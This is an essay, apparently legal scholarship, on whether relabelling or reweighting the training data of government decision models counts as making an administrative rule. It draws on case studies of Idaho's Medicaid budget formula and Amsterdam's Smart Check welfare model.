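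Recommendations can also have large effects when officials make the final decision. Talbert describes how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the "release" recommendation from software that its officers used in detention cases. One study estimated that this halved releases. The agency removed an option rather than changing training data, so a data change could have a much smaller effect. An office that says humans decide can test this by counting how often staff depart from the model's recommendations, and for which applicants.

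The argument's premises do not show that the rule belongs to the engineer or that nobody authorised it. Strandburg divides the work in large decision systems among people who set the goals, people who turn the goals into criteria, and people who apply the criteria to cases. An engineer who decides how equal the groups must be is doing the second job, which she calls rulemaking. Legally, though, the rule normally belongs to the office that adopts it. Italy's 2025 statute on artificial intelligence, which Galetta and D'Ancona describe, makes the official who uses a system solely responsible for the resulting measures.

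A manager who understands the change and approves it can also give it authority, provided the office has the power to make that kind of rule. Boswell and Prakash seem to accept this, since they call for express legislation to govern how public bodies use AI. A more defensible conclusion is that the office has made a rule, possibly without knowing it and possibly without the power to do so.

### Precedent, certainty and like cases

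Training cases are not precedents. A precedent guides later judges through its reasons, while a row of training data contains only facts and an outcome, and no single row determines the model's output. An engineer who flips a label has therefore not overruled a case, so Boswell and Prakash's courtroom comparison fails on this point. This does limited damage to their wider claim, because none of the four tests mentions precedent, and regulations also bind people without being precedents.

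When an engineer changes a past grant to a refusal in the data, the original judgment stands and nobody asks the recipient for the money back. This can be raised as a related objection to calling the change a rule, but it makes the change look more like one, because a new rule also leaves past recipients alone and treats future applicants differently. Reversing her grant would be an order about one matter, in the terms of the Arkansas statute.

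Boswell and Prakash also appeal to legal certainty, arguing that people will struggle to understand the case they must meet if engineers keep altering past decisions to satisfy a statistical measure. For example, an adviser at a local charity might know from helping hundreds of applicants that the office grants claims from families with £900 a month and £650 in rent. After the data change, advice based on that experience would be wrong, and nothing in the regulations or the office's published guidance would have warned her.

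This is a real drawback, but changing the threshold without notice would mislead her just as badly. Certainty is also less valuable when the practice people can rely on is discriminatory, as it was for the southern applicants in the earlier example, who could be fairly certain of refusal. Certainty is therefore a good reason for the office to announce data changes, but a much weaker reason to avoid them.

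The principle that like cases deserve like treatment supports some label changes and counts against others. Copying the labels of the two applications that differed only in postcode preserves the unequal treatment, and changing the refusal to a grant would remove it. Massaging, however, flips labels whether or not the original decision was wrong, so a new northern applicant may lose her claim although earlier applicants with the same facts won theirs. Boswell and Prakash are right that she has been treated differently from those earlier applicants. Their argument is stronger against changing labels to reach a quota than against correcting individual errors.

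### Why unchanged data are not neutral

Boswell and Prakash recommend leaving the training data alone, but that would avoid the problem only if the original file reflected no choices. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the Consiglio di Stato rejected the idea that data is free of choices. It described the criteria for collecting, selecting and ordering data as the product of definite choices and values, "conscious or unconscious". The case concerned teacher transfers, but the court was referring to such tools in general, including predictive models.

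Strandburg points out that training a model takes a great many records, so offices tend to use data collected for another purpose. A judge deciding on bail may want to know whether a defendant would commit a serious crime if released, but the available file may record arrests for any offence. An office that uses the file unaltered accepts those arrests as a loose and biased substitute for what the judge wants to know.

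An office that adopts a model trained on the original labels also makes a rule, by the four tests. When officers decided claims, distrust of the southern estates was a habit that some officers did not share and a new one could ignore. A model trained on their decisions applies the average of those habits to everyone. The resulting practice is general, governs future cases and, if staff follow it, settles how much a postcode should count.

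Officials with legal power to decide produced the original outcomes, and an auditor can compare each one with the paper file. No such official decided that a flipped label should read "refused". This is a good reason to record every change and ask for a justification, but it does not make the original file fair, and an office that keeps that file should have to justify doing so. The correction methods that Boswell and Prakash prefer raise the same issue. One of them sets a general rule for future cases by giving borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group a favourable outcome and those from the other group an unfavourable one.

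### Classification in American law

American administrative law has different procedures for individual decisions and rules. When an agency decides a person's claim, that person gets notice and a chance to be heard. When a federal agency makes a rule, it must usually publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its final choice. In 2008 Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* argued that automated systems were making this division outdated because they both decide individual cases and make rules.

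The federal Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule much as Arkansas does, although it also covers statements of "particular applicability". Both definitions require an agency statement, such as a department's announcement of a new assessment method. An engineer's edit to a file is not an agency statement, so a challenger would have to argue that the office made one when it put the model into use.

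*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* shows how courts have handled the easier kind of case. For about 17 years, nurses used their own judgment to set weekly home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. In 2016 the department replaced that judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers with fixed hours. The people who sued said it had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. Midpage (2017), a summary of the case, lists consequences including going without food and remaining in soiled clothing.

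Arkansas law requires an agency to give notice before it adopts a rule. The notice must give the "terms or substance of the intended action" or describe the subjects and issues involved, according to Justia's *2016 Arkansas Code* (2016). The department published a notice in late 2015, but the recipients argued that it did not disclose the new method. A trial judge temporarily stopped the department from reducing their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017.

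The Supreme Court held only that the recipients were likely to win their argument about the notice, and did not finally decide whether the department had broken the law. According to Midpage, the department argued that the claims were premature, the harm was speculative, the recipients should have gone through its own procedures first, and it had substantially complied with the notice requirement. The department did not dispute in these arguments that the new system was a rule, so the Court did not have to settle whether an algorithm can be one.

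In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules for it. The algorithm was then setting hours for about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a council of legislators approved it within the week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance", but the Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two in April 2019 because the department had done what his order required, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

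Treating the algorithm as a rule brought the recipients a hearing before legislators. Two public health committees recommended against the rules after complaints that the hours of care were inadequate. A subcommittee chairman, Kim Hammer, approved them anyway but told the recipients that the algorithm was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The court cases had made the department follow the right procedure but had not decided how many hours of care anyone should get.

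*Ledgerwood* concerned the adoption of a whole system, so it does not settle what happens when an agency announces a model but not the changes to its training data. Strandburg's analysis is more useful here. She distinguishes the components of a rule from choices that belong in the record of how an agency made it. The components include the outcome to predict, the features the model may use and how officials should combine its score with other information. She puts the selection of training data in the record, along with the choice of algorithm and the tests of the model.

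On that view, dropping a region is a step in making the rule, so the agency should have reasons for it that a court can examine. Flipping outcomes is harder to classify. The original label means that an officer granted the claim. After massaging, it can also mean that the engineer needed another grant to equalise the groups. That changes the outcome the model predicts, which Strandburg counts as part of the rule.

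*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives a hypothetical example of an openly adopted rule. In the example, the US Social Security Administration trains a model on past disability claims and the decisions on them. Under a formal rule, every new claim then goes through the model, which approves the most promising claims at once and moves the least promising to a slower track. The note concludes that an agency could probably satisfy a court by describing how it designed, trained and tested its model, even though nobody can explain each prediction, but that this would sometimes meet the letter of the law without making the agency accountable.

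Suppose the agency retrains its model two years later on relabelled claims. The text of the rule would be the same, but different people would end up on the slow track. Strandburg points out that agencies must explain changes to existing regulations. It would be odd if they could avoid that duty by changing the data instead of the text.

Talbert's own test is narrower. He would require rulemaking when officials must use a system that limits the lawful reasoning open to them and whose structure shapes the record that courts review. His main example is the software that Social Security Administration disability examiners must use to work through a claim. Without amending the regulation, the agency reconfigured the software so that examiners could not inadvertently use one particular rule to direct a decision. Most data changes would fall outside this test because they alter a score but not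 the officer's options or reasons, and the score may never enter the record.

### Classification in Europe

Italian courts have gone furthest in calling an algorithm a rule. In 2015 the education ministry used one to assign newly hired teachers to schools across the country. According to Monterossi, the algorithm sent highly ranked teachers far from home to teach subjects and age groups they had not requested, while lower-ranked colleagues got their preferred posts. In decision 2270 of April 2019, the Consiglio di Stato found the results illogical and irrational and ordered the ministry to assign the teachers to available posts in line with their ranking and preferences.

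The court held that the technical rule governing an algorithm remains "a general administrative rule", which people construct and the machine only applies. Fasano explains the court's reasoning in *Le decisioni automatizzate nella pubblica amministrazione*. Because the software expresses the will of the public body and affects people's legal position in general and abstract terms, it counts as a general administrative act, and a judge can review whether it is logical and reasonable.

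Fasano also reports that some Italian scholars disagree. Some deny that software can be an administrative act, because citizens cannot read a programming language and the administrative body must make its decision before a technician translates it into code. Others accept that it is one but treat it as an internal act or as an instrument for reaching the final decisions. The objection about translation fits the teachers' case fairly well, since the ministry could have written its criteria in ordinary Italian, but it fits a trained model badly because nobody has a complete set of criteria to translate. The training data supply much of the rule's content, so whoever changes the data helps to write the rule.

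The Consiglio di Stato's December ruling, number 8472, concerned another group of teachers. The ministry argued that its algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its own instructions, and the court rejected that ground of appeal. The April decision had approved automation for standardised procedures without discretion, but the court now saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions. It required, at a minimum, that people be able to know the method and its criteria in full, and that the decision be attributable to the body with the power to make it.

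The court said that this knowledge must cover who wrote the algorithm, how it was developed and which data were selected as relevant. Its words could extend to training data, but neither case required the court to decide that. Fasano notes that the April case involved automation that was very simple compared with machine learning. A court would have to go further to hold that relabelling 200 past cases amends an administrative rule.

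In 2018, challengers argued before France's Constitutional Council that an algorithm which revises its own rules takes over regulatory power that belongs to the administration. Monterossi reports that the Council disagreed, partly because the administration must be able to understand how such a system works and changes, and must explain it to the person affected. A public body therefore may not base a decision solely on a system it cannot explain. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a public body that does not know how its contractor changed the data.

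In Spain, the administrative lawyer Andrés Boix Palop argued in 2020 that the algorithms public bodies use to make decisions are regulations and need the same legal safeguards. He reasoned that the program, like a regulation, determines in advance how officials will decide. This reasoning is close to the four tests.

### Private firms and proxies for race

Public offices often leave these choices to someone else. Strandburg notes that many have no data scientists, so they hire a firm or buy a finished product. Confidentiality agreements can then prevent even the office that bought the product from seeing its development records.

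A firm in that position may end up deciding what counts as a proxy for race, because discrimination law names race but does not list every feature that can stand in for it. Besides the zip code, Boswell and Prakash mention a Los Angeles Police Department points system that adds a point for each contact with the police. Residents of heavily patrolled neighbourhoods collect more points, so the total partly reflects where they live. To remove racial information from training data, the firm has to decide whether such a feature reveals too much about race, and then whether to delete it, adjust it or keep it because it also helps predict the outcome.

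Two firms could reasonably disagree about whether to adjust arrest counts. If one does and the other doesn't, people with identical histories in neighbouring counties may receive different scores. When officials follow those scores, each firm's choice is general, governs future cases and settles a question that the law left open. If a firm sells the same product to thirty offices, its choice settles the question in all of them.

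The Consiglio di Stato held that a public body cannot withhold such choices on the ground that they are a supplier's trade secret. It reasoned that companies supplying tools for the exercise of public authority accept the transparency that comes with it. Disclosure would let an office examine and reject the firm's list of proxies, although this may be hard for an office without data scientists.

Firms also make these choices for their own businesses. Monterossi cites a 2016 Bloomberg study of the software Amazon used to choose areas for one-day delivery. The software left out poorer districts such as the Bronx in New York and Roxbury in Boston. Such a choice can affect more people than many regulations do, and discrimination law may apply to it. But Amazon was not exercising public power, so its choice was a business policy. If a benefits office bought the software and followed its scores,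 the same judgment about a postcode would work like a legal rule.

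## Two documented cases: disability budgets in Idaho and welfare checks in Amsterdam

Like Arkansas, Idaho used an algorithm to decide how much help disabled people could have at home. Idaho derived its formula from a file of past cases, and a lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, revealed how much of that file the state had not used. Amsterdam reweighted its training data to make a welfare check fairer, and gave journalists the details when they asked.

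### How Idaho calculated a budget

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for home or community care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution. About 3,600 people were in the program. Each year the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sets a budget for each participant that caps the cost of their plan of services.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation. A contractor's assessor interviews the person, usually with a guardian or relative, and fills in a form of about six pages. For toileting, the assessor chooses "independent", "supervision", "assistance" or "total support". Software, not the assessor, then assigns a dollar amount to each answer.

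The sum starts from a fixed figure called the constant. For one of the plaintiffs, K.C., the calculation for 2011–12 began like this:

| Item | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

The software kept adding and subtracting amounts until it reached her final budget. It is much simpler than today's machine learning, and anyone with the list of amounts could check the sum by hand. But the list does not explain why someone of K.C.'s age should receive $3,190.68 less. The department got the amounts by loading past records into statistical software, so they could only be as good as those records.

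### From 3,512 records to 733

The department started with data from 2009 and 2010 and lost most of it along the way.

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Collected | 3,512 |
| Left after discarding about 1,300 as plainly erroneous | about 2,200 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

Of the about 2,200 records that remained after the first discard, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the department's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million, and 243 had obviously incomplete totals for the claims Medicaid had paid. The software then rejected 265 of the 998 records that staff had loaded. Nobody at the department found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that these records lacked crucial answers from the needs assessment.

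The court wrote that 66 percent of the original sample went unused. That figure fits the records left after the first discard, but about 79 percent of all 3,512 records went unused.

Many of these deletions were sensible individually, since no one would want a formula based partly on a $24 million budget. The department also argued that the losses did not matter because the final sample was statistically significant. A random sample of 733 records can represent a few thousand people well, but records seldom go missing at random. The department's own research analyst, Derrick Snow, found that Region 3, the area around Caldwell, was substantially underrepresented. He attributed this to a change in how staff there kept their database.

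As with the imaginary island district that lost half its files, conditions around Caldwell counted for less even though nobody had decided that they should. The court concluded more broadly that so many known errors pointed to substantial unknown ones and to a lack of quality control.

### How many budgets were too low

The department's own staff expected the formula to set some budgets too low. A program manager estimated that about 15 percent of participants might need more than the calculated amount, while Snow put the share with inadequate budgets at up to 10 percent. In a program of 3,600, those shares are about 540 people and up to 360 people. The department replied that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. The court accepted that this could be true while hundreds of participants still had too little.

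Nobody had counted the people whose budgets were too small. The department knew that it needed to recalculate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily. The program manager testified that the department had always intended to test the tool regularly, but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

For a time, people could ask a staff member to reconsider the software's figure. These reviews raised the budget in 62 percent of cases. That percentage probably overstates how often the formula was wrong across the whole program, since people were more likely to ask for a review when their budget looked too low. Still, the reviews were correcting many budgets, and the department abolished them.

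The appeal process that remained was weak. A manager could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. People who lost at this stage received no reasons. They could request a hearing, but the hearing officer had no power to change a budget. They also could not bring the scoring booklet from their assessment, because its publisher claimed copyright. A difference of a few points in that booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them appeal.

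None of these figures isolates the effect of the missing records. Any formula will set some budgets too low, and Stanley (2017) reports in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* that the plaintiffs' experts also found fundamental flaws in how this one was built. To find out how the deletions affected K.C.'s budget, someone would have had to repair the records, rebuild the formula and compare the two budgets. The court did not need that comparison to rule against the department.

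### A formula nobody could explain

Stanley interviewed Richard Eppink, the legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, who brought the case. People had contacted Eppink because the state had suddenly cut their assistance by 20 or 30 percent. Courthouse News reported that the complaint described cuts of up to 42 percent. Eppink expected the state to explain the new figures, but the Medicaid program told him that the method was a trade secret. He sued in January 2012, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the method.

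None of the officials Eppink questioned under oath could explain how the disclosed formula turned the assessor's answers into a dollar amount. Each said a colleague would know, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle". Eppink thought the staff had probably not realised how bad the formula was, because they trusted a figure that came from a computer.

This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands. The lawsuit avoided it in the way he suggested, by holding the organisation and its leaders to account. It named the department, its director and its Medicaid administrator as defendants, and none of them could escape the case by blaming a colleague.

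Eppink put the cost of testing the formula at about $50,000, and the court ordered the department to pay $400,234.26 in legal fees for the first four years of the case. Few people whose budget had fallen by a few thousand dollars could have paid these costs themselves.

### The 2016 ruling and the ten years since

In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the budget tool was unconstitutional. Under the US Constitution, the state may not take a person's property without due process, and an appeals court had already held in this case that the benefits counted as property. Winmill weighed the importance of the benefits to recipients, the risk of error and the value of better safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would place on the state. He found that the tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights".

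Winmill gave the department 90 days to produce four plans:

- to let participants see the parts of the scoring booklet they needed and use them on appeal;
- to make sure that everyone had a suitable person to help them appeal;
- to define "health and safety" in writing;
- to improve the budget tool and test it regularly.

He also gave preliminary approval to a partial settlement that opened the department's budget methods, models and tools to participants and to the public.

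The ruling contains no standard for deleting records. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool, and Winmill told the parties to work out a better one together. Recipients in Arkansas had won because the department had probably not announced its algorithm properly, whereas the Idaho plaintiffs won because the tool itself was unreliable, which gave the court a reason to examine the data behind it.

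Replacing the tool has taken far longer than striking it down. The parties agreed on a new one in a 2016 settlement, and Courthouse News reported that Winmill thought the work might take two years. Existing budgets would stay in place meanwhile. The court had to set new deadlines in a *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2020). According to an account in the Idaho Legislature's records (2026), the department was preparing by early 2022 to launch its new model in June, but the plaintiffs' lawyers raised further concerns that spring.

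The planned replacement dropped the statistical formula. Staff would instead look up each budget in a table listing the services that a person with a given level of need, in a given type of home, was likely to use. The department could publish and defend such a table, which would not depend on amounts fitted to the old records.

A different part of the process then became secret. To measure need, the department chose the Supports Intensity Scale, a 49-item questionnaire whose publisher refused to let participants see the manual assessors use to score it. The department asked the court to keep the manual from participants. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale denied the request in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). Without the manual, she wrote, the assessment "remains a black box for participants", who could never prove that an assessor had scored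 them wrongly. She also noted that the publisher sold the manual on its own website.

Dale allowed for a compromise, such as independent assessors who had access to the manual and could testify for participants. But the publisher had already let its contract for Idaho expire, and it told the department that it would not permit disclosure to participants under any circumstances. The department had relied on an outside supplier for a central part of its decisions, and that supplier could stop supplying it rather than accept the court's conditions.

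On December 11, 2024, Winmill appointed Ruby Moore as special master, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *ICDD signs on to DRI Statement on the Department of Justice Memorandum*. A special master is an expert who helps a court carry out its orders, and Moore is to work with all sides on a new system. The plaintiffs have won nearly every major ruling, and the court stopped the original cuts. But in November 2025, almost fourteen years after the case began, the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page reported that the state still had not put a fair system in place.

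### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Dutch government resigned in 2021 because it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid repeating the scandal with a model called Smart Check.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

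The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcode. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, any application scoring above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

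The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Each was labeled by whether the case had been "investigation worthy", a judgment that the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The share was higher in the training data because it included only people whom someone had already decided to investigate, so the model had very little data on ordinary applicants.

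### Four ways to measure the same bias

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained results for the original model broken down by nationality.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | People flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
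| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it had a higher false discovery rate for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake.

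Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear the same amount of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw that rate as a measure of the predictions' efficiency.

This choice was defensible, but it disadvantaged honest non-Dutch applicants. The figures in the table imply that the labels marked about 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating. Suppose the city had equalized the false positive share at 14 percent, so that 14 of every 100 applicants in each group were wrongly flagged. Of every 100 applicants, 53 Dutch and 40 non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. An honest Dutch applicant would have a 26 percent chance of being flagged, and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 35 percent chance.

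No adjustment to the model can remove this conflict. The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same people but divide by different totals, so both can be equal across the two groups only if the totals match or the model never flags anyone wrongly. Someone has to decide which measure matters more. The 47 and 60 percent figures also depend on the investigators' judgments, so if the investigators had been harsher on foreigners, the calculation would reflect that.

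### What the reweighting did

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center also reports that the model was 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men.

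The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few public bodies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it reweighted the training data in this direction:

| Past cases | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
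|---|---|---|
| Investigation worthy | weight raised | weight lowered |
| Not investigation worthy | weight lowered | weight raised |

Kamiran and Calders's formula gives the same pattern whenever one group has more than its share of unfavourable labels. The model therefore became less likely to flag applications that resembled those of blameless non-Western applicants. Nationality was not among the model's 15 features, so the change had to work through whatever those applicants had in common in the features it did use.

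In tests, Western and non-Western applicants ended up with almost the same false positive share, and the city's internal tests showed a 20 percent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city could continue "because it was fair".

The revised model was fair by the measure and for the groups that the city had chosen. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially. Full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, were at an even greater disadvantage. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

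Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still treated migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unfairly. The effect on parents supports his general point. Reweighting by nationality changed how the model treated everyone whose circumstances resembled those of the reweighted cases, but the city had decided only how the model should treat different nationalities. By the four tests for a legal rule, the reweighting comes closer than anything in Idaho to engineers making policy through data, at least for the period when the model screened real applicants.

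### The reversal in the live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and people whom the model flagged could now be investigated. Sources differ on the dates. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and the city's entry in the national register of algorithms gives April to July.

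The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports also found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and barely changed the chance that one would find something. According to openresearch.amsterdam, however, the city's final evaluation suggested that the model performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

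The journalists' account seems the stronger of the two because they published the figures behind it. But it is unclear what the model was compared with. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city with no caseworkers' results from the same months.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports has a good explanation for the extra investigations. A model trained on a file in which more than half of cases warranted investigation will overestimate how many ordinary applicants do, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the flags, but a low threshold does not explain why the errors shifted from foreigners to Dutch nationals.

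The reweighting may have overcorrected for the 2023 applicants. Those applicants may also have differed from the earlier ones, or the investigators who decided which flags were wrong may have judged differently. With about 1,600 applications divided by sex and nationality, chance could also account for part of the reported reversal. The reversal comes from comparing the original model on one set of applicants with the reweighted model on another, so both the model and the applicants changed. Running both models on the pilot applications would help to separate the two effects, although the city would know the right answer only for people someone had investigated.

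Even the earlier steps are hard to retrace. Although the city had taken unusual care over fairness, it had not kept the records it needed to repeat its own experiment. When it re-ran its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they led to the same broad conclusions.

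In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Some team members had wanted about another year to test and refine it. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The city gave applications back to its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning the work to them was also a decision. The city had tried to correct the model's bias but had made no systematic attempt to correct its staff's.

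### Who knew about the reweighting

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data in January 2023. Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get such material in other investigations, but Amsterdam complied at once. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals.

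People who relied on the official register would have learned much less. The English version of the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an automatic translation from Dutch, states that the city trained Smart Check on historical data with 15 data points, and that a bias analysis found the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It does not mention that the city had reweighted the data to get that result. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended, but it still presents the favourable test results without mentioning the reversal. The contact it gives for questions is a general email address, with no named official.

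The people most affected by Smart Check gave their views too early to judge the version with reweighted data. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the project in the autumn of 2021. Its objections led the team to drop some features, including age. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end and stopped taking part. The team discovered the model's bias that May and reweighted the data afterwards.

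Elected members of the city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month for which officials had scheduled the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" when it should have had a vote. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions such as what counts as bias. Officials had settled one of those questions, the choice of the false positive share, before the council knew the project existed.

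### Litigation and disclosure compared

The two cases came to light in different ways partly because the effects were easier to notice in Idaho. An Idaho participant whose budget had dropped by thousands of dollars knew that something had changed and could ask why. In Amsterdam, caseworkers had been sending applicants to investigators for years, so a Dutch woman wrongly flagged in the pilot could not have guessed from the investigators' letter that the city had reweighted anything. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to expose data changes that cut something people already have than changes that slightly raise their chance of being investigated.

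The Idaho lawsuit was slow and costly, but the court could make officials testify, stop the cuts and award costs. The journalists in Amsterdam had no such powers and relied on the city's willingness to cooperate. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have sent it false figures, although it saw no sign of that. But the Dutch process was quick, and officials stopped Smart Check within months of the pilot, while Idaho still has no replacement for its budget tool.

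The Amsterdam reweighting was also much easier to examine than the Idaho deletions. The city's team had to name the groups, choose a measure of fairness and test the result, and outsiders could question each step. Idaho's staff lost most of their records through a series of small failures, and at the time they did not ask why the software had rejected the last 265. Boswell and Prakash directed their criticism at engineers who repair data on purpose. These two cases suggest that careless cleaning can be harder than deliberate repair to trace to a decision that anyone remembers making.

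## Correcting the model or its results instead of the data

Boswell and Prakash want engineers to leave the training data unchanged and address unfairness later, in one of two ways. In-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs. Boswell and Prakash consider both methods more transparent than changing the data, and they expect neither to shift precedent, because the past cases stay the same.

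### A penalty during training

An ordinary training algorithm only tries to reduce errors. In 2012 Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues gave it a further aim by adding a penalty for predictions that depend on a protected characteristic. In simplified form, the algorithm minimises

prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty is zero when the predictions contain no information about a person's group, and it rises as they contain more. The engineer sets the penalty's weight, λ (lambda), before training. The higher λ is, the more errors the algorithm allows in exchange for a lower penalty.

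Suppose the benefits office's algorithm has only two formulas to choose from, and picks the one with the lower total.

| Formula | Prediction error | Penalty | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.2 | Total if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on postcode | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Hardly uses postcode | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.365 |

The algorithm still picks the postcode formula when λ is 0.2, but it switches to the other formula at about 0.27 and so picks that one when λ is 0.5. Suppose the office grants claims that score above 0.5, and a northern applicant scores 0.52 on the postcode formula and 0.48 on the other. She loses her grant if the engineer sets λ at 0.5 instead of 0.2.

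Boswell and Prakash like this approach because it makes the penalty explicit, which is true for anyone who can read the training code. A manager or a judge can assess a five-point gap in grant rates, but λ has no natural unit, so a value of 0.5 means nothing to them until someone has trained the model and measured the result.

They also recommend adversarial training, which Alex Beutel and colleagues studied in 2017. It uses neural networks, models that pass the facts of a case through successive layers of calculation. Two networks share one of these layers. One uses the shared layer's numbers to predict the outcome, and the other uses them to predict the person's group. The algorithm adjusts the shared layer to make the outcome easier to predict and the group harder. If this works, little information about ethnicity remains in the shared layer, even though the networks received the person's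 postcode.

Here too the engineer has to choose how much weight to give the second aim. The result is harder to check than a penalty on a simple formula, because nobody can tell by inspecting the layer what information it has lost. If the second network fails to identify the group, that may only mean that the network was weak.

### Reversing results near the threshold

Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang proposed a simple form of post-processing in 2012. The model scores everyone as usual, but the office sets a band around its threshold. Inside the band, group membership decides the result. With a threshold of 0.5 and a band from 0.45 to 0.55, four applicants would fare like this:

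| Group | Score | Result without the band | Result with the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | granted | granted |
| A | 0.53 | granted | refused |
| B | 0.47 | refused | granted |
| B | 0.42 | refused | refused |

Like massaging, the band targets borderline cases, but it reverses the results of people who are waiting for an answer rather than old outcomes in a file. In effect, the office has set a pass mark of 0.55 for group A and 0.45 for group B.

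A symmetrical band can also change how much the office spends. If 300 applicants from A score between 0.50 and 0.55, and 100 from B score between 0.45 and 0.50, the office makes 200 fewer grants. To keep spending the same amount, it would need a band that extends further on one side than the other.

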